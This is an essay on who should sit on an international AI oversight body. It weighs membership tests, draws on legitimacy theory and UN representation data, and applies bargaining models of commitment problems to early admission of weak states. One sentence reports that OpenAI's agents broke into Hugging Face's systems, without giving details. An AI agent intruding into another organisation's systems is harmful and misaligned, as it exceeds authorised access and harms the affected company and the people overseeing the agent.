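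Trager expects checking to be easy because laws are public. For example, the organisation could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American statutes and executive orders, without sending anyone there. But a government could comply on paper by passing a good law and not enforcing it. He would partly close this gap by collecting data from the firms that rent out computing power. A Bulgarian summary of his article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), adds that he does not expect the arrangement to match nuclear verification, or to catch secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

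Of the demanding tests, this one rewards the most useful behaviour. A state qualifies by regulating AI, and building a frontier model does not help. States with no AI industry have the least to lose by complying, because they have no powerful developers lobbying against the rules. Their certificates would still have some value, because data centres and developers can move to whichever country regulates least.

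A new organisation has no certified members at first, so somebody has to choose the founders by another test. The Bulgarian summary reports that Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting them from the rules. Since the two hold most of the world's AI compute, the seats reward capability in an organisation that otherwise certifies good regulation. Either country could also block a decision to put itself on the list, unless the founders barred states from judging their own cases.

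He would start without China and the United States if necessary, because their companies would still have to follow the rules to sell in Europe, India, Japan and elsewhere. He thinks both countries would probably join if their trading partners did. Threatening to cut off supplies would put less pressure on China, since the Netherlands and Japan already restrict what they sell to it. Relaxing those controls might be a better inducement, but the United States, which leads the restrictions, would have to agree.

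Other governments have been looking for a way to start without the strongest AI powers. In September 2026, about twenty states and the EU called for an international body on AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them. A high capability threshold would exclude most of this group, though its members do have customers for AI. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states to make access to their combined markets depend on testing before release and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their essay, says that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* finds that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market scale to keep some independence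 in AI, although it addresses industrial policy rather than safety rules.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying a mixture of these approaches. He wants the G20 to agree on a "pact" of common AI standards at its leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, an unnamed senior figure described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and a coalition of the willing would go ahead without members who refused.

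### Being affected by the risks

The last test is based on the principle that people should have a say in rules that affect them. On this view, a country can claim a seat because of how AI may affect it, even if it has no AI capabilities of its own. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* observes that a handful of companies in two countries own frontier models and the income from them, while job losses will spread worldwide. Those losses will fall especially hard on economies that export the kinds of service work AI agents are learning to do.

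Almost every country could pass this test, so the founders would soon have to ask which risks count and how much, and governments disagree about that. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in the global South see the risks differently from the few countries that lead AI development. Every country would have a similar claim if the body counted only catastrophic misuse, but if it counted lost jobs, a country that earns much of its foreign income from call centres and software would have a stronger claim than one that exports oil.

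The test gives a state no reason to build or regulate AI, but it does reward a government for documenting harm. This could help a body that needs incident reports from many places, but it could also encourage exaggeration. The test therefore works better as a ground for reserving some seats than as the only condition of entry. The places for non-frontier states on Trager and colleagues' board could serve this purpose. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, similarly asks for a voice for developing economies alongside frontier states and middle powers.

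### How six actors fare

The table applies the tests to six states. Some answers depend on the measure chosen. Here, a state passes the shared-values test if it belonged to the OECD's combined AI partnership at the 2024 merger, and the capability test if it has a home developer within about a year of the world's best. No organisation certifies countries against safety standards yet, so that column is a judgement about their current laws.

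| Actor | Sovereign state | Shared values | Frontier capability | Chokepoint | Safety standards | Affected by risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: chip design, models | Doubtful | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: magnets | Doubtful | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: lithography | Likely | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Only at a low threshold | No | Unclear | Yes |
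| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes, heavily |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | No | Within reach | Yes |

The tests of statehood and of being affected admit all six states, so they don't help decide which of them should have more influence. Each of the other four tests produces a different list.

China would fail a test based on shared values but pass one based on capability. Excluding it would make the body easier to run but leave out the second-largest developer of frontier AI, while admitting it would mean working without much trust. Trust matters more than including every major developer when members exchange methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, but including every major developer matters more for an agreement to halt training.

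Whether the Netherlands or the Emirates has the stronger claim to membership depends on the test. SCSP's plan would give the Emirates their own seat if Falcon's developer was above the threshold. The Dutch have no such developer and do not belong to the G20, so they would have to rely on the EU to represent them. In Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, Dutch cooperation is close to indispensable, because denying chips would fail if ASML's machines reached an uncertified country. The Emirates are one of the customers the agreement would regulate. If founders counted compute by location, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would make the Emirates look strong. But SCSP goes by where developers are headquartered, so the campus would add nothing unless an Emirati developer trained its models there.

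India is the clearest case of a state that these tests may undervalue. Like Kenya, it has no frontier developer and no chokepoint. But it belongs to the G20 and to the inner group of Pax Silica, and LaForge and Orr list it first among the middle powers whose markets could influence AI companies. None of the six tests measures market size. India's large export industry in software and office services also makes it one of the countries most exposed to the job losses that Tech Policy Press describes. If founders set a capability threshold now, outside the G20, they would exclude India in the years when its position is most likely to change.

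Kenya fails the values test only because the test is based on membership in the OECD partnership, and Kenya was not a member. It holds competitive elections and already belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. It cannot meet the capability or chokepoint tests for the foreseeable future, but it could meet a safety standard within a few years by passing laws and accepting outside help with monitoring.

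The United States might find the same standard harder to meet, although it passes every other test. LaForge and Orr complain that Washington has taken no meaningful regulatory action on frontier AI, and a government with powerful developers at home faces far more resistance to binding rules than one without them. An organisation that applied its safety test strictly could therefore certify Kenya and list the United States. Under Trager's plan, the United States would still remain a member because its place in the core group would be permanent.

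## What makes a membership rule legitimate?

Kenya might well object if it had to earn a certificate while the United States kept a permanent seat without one. The objection would be about legitimacy, which has two meanings. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to make rules and expect others to follow them. Sociological legitimacy is the belief, among governments or the public, that the body has that right.

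Voters may distrust a fair organisation because their leaders blame it for unpopular decisions, or trust an unfair one because they know little about it. Founders need governments to see a body as legitimate because governments comply more readily with rules they accept. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 study for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that export controls make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI governance. If so, countries that were not consulted about chip controls may be suspicious when the governments that imposed them propose a safety body.

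The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished legitimacy that comes from people taking part in decisions from legitimacy that comes from solving their problems. Membership seems to concern the first kind, but it also affects whether a body can solve problems. A body without the main AI developers cannot restrain them, and one that gives each of 193 governments a veto may never decide anything.

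### The claim that everyone should have a seat

The General Assembly's rule of one vote per state follows from the UN Charter's principle that members are sovereign equals, but sovereign equality doesn't entitle a state to join every organisation. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, so non-members don't have to follow an organisation's rules, and few people think the OECD wrongs Kenya by not making it a member.

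The argument is stronger when a body's rules affect non-members. Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, Kenya could legally refuse the standards, but it would lose exports to trade bans if it did, so its consent would not be entirely free.

A second argument is that the people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, applied this principle to governments at the General Assembly in September 2026, saying that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Africa's foreign minister asked for an African stake in the rules and linked it to the continent's critical minerals. The minerals add an argument from bargaining power, because African governments could withhold them. Barbados has no comparable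 supply, so its claim rests on being affected.

The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that this principle, taken literally, would give almost everyone a say in almost everything, because who is affected depends on the options decision-makers consider as well as the one they choose. Some theorists therefore limit it to people the rules govern. Under this narrower version, Kenya would have a strong claim to help write a certification standard that its exporters had to meet, but a weaker claim to a say in the G7's voluntary code for developers.

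Another, more practical reason to hear from affected governments is that they raise subjects others neglect. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict among the topics that matter to some regions but rarely reach the agendas of the major initiatives.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

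Philosopher Allen Buchanan and political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for global institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They wanted it to require more than usefulness but less than full justice, since people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can support. They also thought state consent was not enough. Many governments do not represent their citizens, and a weak state may consent only because stronger states can make it worse off for refusing.

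Their standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states and sets three further conditions. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative may clearly do better. Its conduct must also roughly match its own stated procedures and goals, a condition they call institutional integrity.

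Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, because the facts are disputed and the institution holds most of the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require it to publish reliable information and be accountable. Outsiders, including independent experts and civil society groups, must be able to challenge its performance and the terms of its accountability.

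A small body, such as a certification organisation with a limited board, might pass this test if it published its assessments, heard appeals from the countries it listed and let outside researchers check its work. A body that hid its decisions would fail even with universal membership. The permanent seats in Trager's plan would also violate the integrity condition if their holders can block their own listing, because the organisation would claim to apply one standard to everyone while exempting its two most important members.

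The requirement of democratic consent suits AI less well. It counts the agreement of democracies such as India or Senegal, which helps some weak states, but it does not count China's. A safety body could therefore meet the requirement without China, the second-largest developer of frontier AI. Its legitimacy would then depend mostly on Buchanan and Keohane's condition on benefits, since a body that could not reduce the danger would have little to offer its members.

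### Where the figure of 118 excluded countries comes from

The best-known evidence that existing bodies exclude weak states is a count by the Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. Of the 193 UN members, seven were parties to all seven AI initiatives it examined, and 118 were parties to none. The UN's trade agency has used the same figure.

The sample consisted of the OECD's AI principles and the G20's AI principles, both from 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention between 2022 and 2024, the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration of 2022, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, and the Seoul ministerial declaration of 2024. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the text itself. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union did not count. The 118 were spread very unevenly across the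 UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Members | Parties to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The figure of seven depends partly on which initiatives were counted. One was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could be party to all of them, and they all were. Two countries outside the G7 were party to the other six, so without the G7 statement nine countries would be party to every initiative. The 118 would stay the same, because every G7 member was also party to the other six.

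That larger number depends more on the Advisory Body's decision to exclude UN instruments and regional initiatives. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had the support of 193 member states, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Including it would have almost eliminated the group of 118. The exclusion makes sense for measuring how selective the clubs are, but it also suits a UN body that goes on to recommend a larger role for the UN.

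The count gives a signature on a declaration the same weight as two years of treaty drafting, and it doesn't distinguish countries that were excluded from those that weren't interested. Governments outside the OECD can adhere to its principles, but only governments that Britain invited could sign at Bletchley. The count therefore shows only that most of Africa, Asia and Latin America had no part in the texts that rich countries had done most to shape by mid-2024. This is a narrower conclusion than the claim in the ITU's 2025 report that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. Since mid-2024, the UN dialogue has given all 193 member states a place to speak.

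The Advisory Body called the early clubs' selectivity understandable while governments were still experimenting, but thought that global representation became more important as governance matured. It gave no date or threshold for that change, so members of a club could always say that it was too early for global representation.

### What a seat does not provide

Wide membership gives seats to governments, which may poorly represent the people AI affects. An official who wants to use AI for surveillance has different interests from the citizens he would watch. One vote per state also gives each citizen of Tuvalu far more weight than each citizen of India. If the reason for granting a seat is that affected people deserve a say, giving it to their government only partly achieves that.

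Weak states also do not share one view that a few of them could represent. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Nigeria's vice-president, delivering his president's statement, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president argued against regulating in advance, while Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked during those negotiations whether safety was a way to keep the technology from them. She also said that governments were now moving closer together on safety.

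The shortage of expertise in most governments is another limit, because a delegate who cannot judge a technical standard will probably follow an ally or a company. In an opinion article in IPS Journal, a former OECD official asks who would represent each country. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the former official says those ministries cannot investigate or penalise companies.

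Fixing this would cost money. The Advisory Body estimated that AI capacity-building needs $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. That estimate covers computing power, data, model development and training, so enough staff for a competent delegation should cost much less. A founder that offers weak states votes but no money for technical staff gives them little.

The most serious objection to relying on broad membership is that an inclusive body may fail to prevent harm. A weak state usually cannot test models itself or pressure the companies that make them. It may therefore depend on an effective international body more than the United States does, and gain less from a vote in a deadlocked one. The Carnegie Endowment accordingly expects several institutions with different memberships, some universal and others limited to countries that share values or have relevant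 capabilities. This lets a small group act, but leaves open how the group would be accountable to everyone else.

### The Security Council hears from the laboratories

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, justified the topic by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain.

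The Council has 15 members. Its five permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that this list still reflects the world of 1945. The ten elected members in 2026, none of them chosen for their knowledge of AI, were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, according to ABC Color's *Los miembros no permanentes de Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU exigen* (2026). Of the six states compared in the previous section, only the United States and China had seats. The Netherlands had none despite ASML's machines, and neither did India despite its large market.

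France chose a briefing, where normally only Council members and invitees speak. The Council's AI meeting in September 2025 had been an open debate, and a UN transcript shows that other participants could ask to speak. The change of format probably made the meeting shorter and more focused, but most governments lost their chance to take part.

Four people briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IPS Journal complains that, apart from the member states' own representatives, no women and nobody from the global South or civil society spoke. It points out that France could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It also says the briefing did not cover AI's effects on jobs and society.

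The choice of company speakers can be defended. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, so both companies had first-hand knowledge that few diplomats had. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Altman himself said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Delangue came closer to the concerns of weak states. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he told the Council that the greater danger was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, including between strong countries and the rest.

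Two weak states used their seats to make that case themselves to an audience that included the American and Chinese representatives and the heads of the companies. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

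The elected members' seats did not give them much control. Any permanent member can veto a substantive Council decision, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A month before the meeting, the ten elected members had publicly protested that the Council still had not chosen the chairs of its subsidiary bodies, eight months into the year. According to ABC Color, only the permanent members did not join the protest. If elected members cannot get chairs appointed, they are unlikely to get an AI rule adopted over American opposition.

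### Whether the public cares more about participation or results

Survey experiments test what makes people regard an international organisation as legitimate. Researchers randomly assign respondents different descriptions of an organisation, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the descriptions. These experiments measure belief in a body's right to rule, and even overwhelming public approval would not prove that the right exists.

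Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran an experiment with population samples in four countries for *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). They described economic, security and climate bodies, and varied how democratic, expert and fair the bodies' procedures and results were. Both procedures and results affected people's confidence, and neither could substitute for the other. More qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies. An AI organisation could be either an economic or a security body, so the public might judge it differently depending on how its founders presented it.

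Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera studied representation more directly in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022). They asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN that differed in nine features. Respondents tended to favour keeping or increasing the UN's authority and liked bodies that would represent citizens more directly. Their preferences also depended on whether a reform would raise or lower their own country's influence.

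This last result is a problem for founders who hope that a fair rule will be accepted everywhere. Indians may well see a larger role for India as fair, while Americans see it as a loss. Neither experiment concerned AI, and respondents judged descriptions of rules rather than living under them. Still, the two experiments suggest that founders should not expect good results to make up for a closed process, or an open process to make up for bad results.

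### Are weak states owed a seat even if they never grow?

Many arguments for admitting weak states early depend on their future power, because a state that expects to be strong may later break rules it had no part in writing. These arguments apply much better to India than to Tuvalu. Arguments from legitimacy don't depend on growth. They apply to Tuvalu because it is a sovereign state and AI will affect its people, even if it never trains a model.

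How strongly these arguments support an outside country's claim depends on how the body's decisions affect that country. A laboratory that pools its members' money, or a network that exchanges secret test methods, places no obligations on Tuvalu, so Tuvalu has no evident right to join. Tuvalu has a much stronger claim to a say when a body sets standards and punishes countries that ignore them. It should be able to comment before members adopt the rules, see the reasons for them and appeal against being listed as non-compliant. If the body claims to make rules for the whole world, it is hard to justify denying Tuvalu a vote.

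A state can have a vote without having a veto or a seat on the council that makes daily decisions. If the United States and China agreed to halt dangerous training runs and bound only themselves, Tuvalu would benefit, and waiting for every government to approve the halt could leave Tuvalu's people in greater danger. Tuvalu would have a stronger claim to a vote if the two countries then stopped others from buying chips, because the agreement would now restrict states that had never accepted it. Pakistan's foreign minister warned about this gatekeeping.

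Weak states have a good claim to be heard wherever rules bind or penalise them, but not an unconditional right to a seat in every oversight body. Tuvalu's claim to be heard is as good as India's. A founder who wants to give India more say than Tuvalu now, because India may become powerful, needs a separate argument about stability.

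## Why admit weak actors before they grow strong?

The stability argument for admitting weak actors early is that their bargaining power may grow. In ten years India may be strong enough to demand a larger role in an oversight body than the founders would offer today, and it could threaten to leave if they refused. Its government would probably settle for less now, so founders who made a deal early might concede less and avoid a later dispute.

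An agreement made while India is weak has to survive India's growth. Political scientists have studied this problem in their work on the causes of war.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

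In his model, a declining state and a rising state divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. To see how it works, suppose that each period's benefits are worth 0.9 times those of the period before, which makes the whole future stream worth 10 today. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning a war now and a 60% chance from the next period onwards. A war would cost the declining state 1. Its prospects are then as follows:

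- If it fights now, it expects 80% of 10, minus the cost of 1, which is 7.
- If it fights in the next period, it expects 40% of 10, minus 1, which is 3.
- The rising state knows this, so from the next period it will leave the declining state only 0.3 per period, which is worth 3 in total, and take 0.7 for itself.
- Today the rising state can offer at most the whole of the first period's benefits. Waiting is therefore worth no more than 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining state.

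The declining state attacks because 7 is more than 3.7. Yet both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.75 to 0.25 in the declining state's favour. That split would be worth 7.5 to the declining state and 2.5 to the rising one, which could expect at most 2 from a war. They cannot have it because the rising state would demand 0.7 as soon as it was strong enough, and no higher authority would stop it.

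Fearon's general condition for an attack is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition holds easily.

Both governments in this model know the odds and understand each other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, though it does not expect an attack. Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

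*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism operates well beyond wars between rival states. It needs only two parties who share a stream of benefits and can each lock in a share at some loss. Staging a coup is one way to do this, and shielding a policy from the next government is another. The rising party can offer at most everything it has today, plus whatever will be left in future after it has taken what its new strength allows. If the other party can lock in more than that now, the bargain fails.

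Powell also found how large the shift has to be. When both sides care a good deal about the future, bargaining breaks down if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that a fight would destroy. If a fight would destroy 20%, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. The two sides can adjust to smaller shifts by changing their shares. By this measure most weak actors pose no commitment problem, because a country that goes from no AI industry to a modest one never becomes strong enough to overturn a bargain.

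The founders of an AI oversight body may decline, at least relative to others, and they can lock in an advantage by means far short of war. They can refuse to sell chips, write standards that suit their own companies, or close the membership. A government that expects a rival to catch up may prefer to slow it down now, at some cost to its own exporters, because it does not trust the rival to show restraint later. Early admission is meant to make such steps unnecessary. But a seat does not by itself make a rising state's promises more believable. The rising state in Fearon's model would also have signed a permanent split, and its promise was still not believable.

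Fearon does describe one remedy, which is for a rising state to give up or limit part of its new strength to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some as well, in this way. An AI equivalent might be for a country to let outsiders inspect its data centres or help run them. The Emirati and Saudi deals with American companies already resemble this a little, because the American side keeps some operational control.

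Membership can also make the problem worse if it brings chips, engineers or access to models, because the founders are then making concessions that increase the weak actor's power. Fearon's example is Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin some small islands partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Powell finds that a transfer of this kind breaks a bargain only if it produces a sudden jump in strength. In his version, where fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points if d is 20%. Founders who want to share computing power with a new member therefore have a reason to do so in stages.

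### What an early offer is worth

A simple example shows when an early deal pays. Suppose that advanced AI will later produce benefits worth 1 in total. A weak state's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it, will be worth 0.05 if the state stays weak and 0.40 if it grows strong. It has a 30% chance of growing. If it waits, it can expect:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155

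The founders offer it a fixed share of 0.16 today. That is slightly better than waiting, so the state accepts.

If the state then grows, it will hold a share of 0.16 when it could get 0.40 outside, so the deal lasts only if the state would lose at least 0.24 in other ways by leaving. Founders can increase this loss, for example by making chip supplies depend on membership, but it would have to be larger than the whole share the state received for joining.

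If leaving costs less, a state that has grown can use the threat of leaving to renegotiate. Suppose exit costs 0.10. The state could then get a net 0.30 outside, so the founders would have to raise its share to 0.30 to keep it. The table shows how much the founders should expect to give up in each case.

| Arrangement | State's share if it stays weak | State's share if it grows | Founders' expected payment |
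|---|---|---|---|
| No early offer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.155 |
| Early offer of 0.16, exit costs 0.24 or more | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Early offer of 0.16, exit costs 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.202 |
| Early offer of 0.16, exit is free | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.232 |

An early offer without exit costs is the worst arrangement for the founders. They give up an extra share in the 70% of cases where the state stays weak and save nothing in the 30% where it grows. Founders who foresaw this would offer less at the start. With an exit cost of 0.10, the state would accept a first share of about 0.093, because it could count on 0.30 if it grew. The share the founders expect to give up would then fall back to 0.155.

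The founders can also break their promises, and in this example that is the more likely failure. In seven cases out of ten, they will owe 0.16 to a state that could get only 0.05 elsewhere. They could save 0.11 by quietly cutting its funding or moving decisions to a smaller group, and the state could do little about it. A government in Nairobi should therefore ask what would stop the founders from doing so before it values an early seat at 0.16.

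### When the founders gain

Even under the binding deal in the table, the founders give up 0.160 of the benefits, 0.005 more than they would give up on average by waiting. If both sides care only about averages and nothing is lost by waiting, no early deal can leave the founders better off than waiting would. The benefits always add up to 1, so whatever the state gains by joining early comes from the founders. A risk-neutral state will not accept less than 0.155, and the founders have no reason to offer more.

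Waiting can destroy value, however, if the growing state and the founders fight over the state's new share. The contest might be a round of export bans or a year in which the body could agree on nothing. If the state's growth led to a contest that cost the founders 0.10, the expected cost of waiting would rise by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, to 0.185. The early deal at 0.16 would then save them 0.025, and it would break even if the contest cost them only about 0.017. This is the strongest argument for early admission. Fearon's and Powell's work supports early admission in this case, because they expect a costly contest when power shifts quickly.

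The founders can also gain if the weak state dislikes risk, because it will then give up some of its expected benefits in return for a guaranteed share. Economists often represent this dislike with a square-root function, which makes each additional gain count for less than the one before. On that assumption, the weak state values its gamble as highly as a certain share of 0.12:

(0.7 × √0.05 + 0.3 × √0.40)² ≈ 0.12

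An offer of 0.13 would then leave both sides better off. The assumption seems plausible for a poor country with no AI industry, which might care much more about securing some benefits than about a small chance of a large share. It is less plausible for a government that sees its country as a future great power. The states most likely to grow may be the least willing to accept such an offer.

Both gains still depend on what a state would lose by leaving. Part of that loss may come from giving up the cooperation itself, without any punishment. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a formal study of how international institutions can keep their members without force, finds that self-enforcing arrangements exist for "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most. Protection against dangerous AI models may be such a good, since a model released from the least careful country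 can harm people everywhere. If so, a state that left after growing strong would lose some of its own safety, whereas it would lose nothing comparable by leaving a scheme that only divided money.

In an extreme case, no penalty may be large enough to hold a member. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The writer thinks a country that developed it alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could constrain it. Trade sanctions and isolation, the usual costs of breaking a treaty, would then lose their force. The estimate is one person's judgement, but the point about penalties follows from the definition of such an advantage. Early admission can therefore prepare for a member whose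 outside option rises to 0.40, but it cannot hold one whose outside option is close to everything.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The example assumes that the founders and the weak state are bargaining over one share. They might also agree on a general rule for dividing seats and benefits, which may be easier while the future is unclear. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan make the general case in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They describe a veil of uncertainty, in which parties choose rules without knowing which of them the rules will later favour.

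Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer, who will oppose a cut in the support price for milk because he knows what it would cost him. But he might support a rule against political interference in any price, since he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose once it covered everything he buys and sells. The uncertainty grows if the rule will last a long time. People who can't predict their own position tend to choose rules that protect them from the worst results. In another of their examples, a community considers choosing by lot which member goes to prison. Almost everyone would reject the idea, even though everyone would have the same chance of being chosen.

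This differs from philosopher John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, which asks people to reason as if they did not know their place in society. Brennan and Buchanan's parties know who they are and follow their own interests. According to the economics website Econlib, Buchanan's standard example was accident law. Drivers know a lot about themselves, but few can say whether they will cause a future crash or be its victim, so they can agree on who should pay.

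The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of international institutions. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states build institutions for some cross-border problems but fail with others that look similar, and he proposed a model he called institutional bargaining. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he described the veil of uncertainty as arising from whatever makes it hard for participants to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time. He thought that uncertainty was not enough, and that forming institutions also depends largely on the interplay of different types of leaders, including some who use their power and others who contribute ideas.

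For an AI body, how the rule is designed therefore matters as much as when it is adopted. If a treaty names India as a council member for five years, every government knows exactly who gains. If the treaty instead gave a council seat, for the next thirty years, to any state whose share of the world's computing power passed a fixed level, Brazil, Vietnam and Nigeria could each imagine both qualifying and being outvoted by one of the others. They would have reason to make the threshold reachable and to protect the states that never reached it.

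The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to the benefits of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While many projects still have a chance of winning the race to develop AI, each has a selfish reason to support a rule that makes the winner share. As the race nears its end, the leader can see that the rule would cost it a great deal and becomes less interested in agreeing to it. Bostrom suggested that companies could promise to share profits above an extremely high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost a company almost nothing when made, because the company would be very unlikely ever to earn that much.

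Such a promise is cheap to make but may be hard to enforce, because a company that passed the threshold would face the whole cost at once and have the money and influence to contest it. Founders need to account for both Bostrom's argument, which explains why parties would sign early, and Fearon's, which explains why they might not pay.

A more basic objection is that founders usually know their own position quite well. An economist writing on Econlib (2010) argued that some constitutional rules may come from real uncertainty, but that most permanently lock in existing political advantages. His evidence came from the United States Constitution, a small sample, and he proposed testing the claim on Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215. Some AI proposals still fit his description. Trager's plan for an AI stability organisation would give the United States and China permanent seats, a rule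 neither would have written behind a veil of ignorance.

Middle-ranked countries are the most uncertain about how strong they will be in AI. The United States and China can expect to be among the strongest for years, while Vietnam and Brazil can't be sure which of them will be ahead in 2036. This uncertainty may help middle powers and weak states agree on a common position about thresholds and benefit shares. It will do less to persuade the United States to make concessions to them, unless American leaders begin to doubt that their lead will last.

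### Rival bodies

Another reason for founders to admit weak actors is that those left out can join someone else's organisation. SCSP had this danger in mind when it proposed seating China in its G20 forum. It cites the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement, as evidence that China can take the lead where others have not and propose its own standards. The example is imperfect because the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, not China, launched the negotiations. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, is a closer precedent.

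The World AI Cooperation Organization seems to support the argument more directly. China was outside most of the Western-led bodies when it proposed the organisation, and so were most of the states that signed. But that doesn't prove exclusion led to the new organisation. China took part in the Bletchley summit and supports the UN's work on AI, and it might have wanted a headquarters in Shanghai even if it had belonged to every Western-led body.

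The argument works differently for weak states than for strong ones like China. Togo or Dominica could not found a serious rival body, but a stronger state outside the existing body could, and it would need members. Dozens of small signatories help an organisation claim that it speaks for the world. The main reason to admit weak states early is therefore to keep them from joining such a rival.

Admitting weak states early does not reliably keep them out of rival bodies. Brazil and Kazakhstan, among others, already have seats on both sides, since none of the bodies asked for exclusivity. Founders could demand it, but many weak states would then have to choose, and some would choose the other side.

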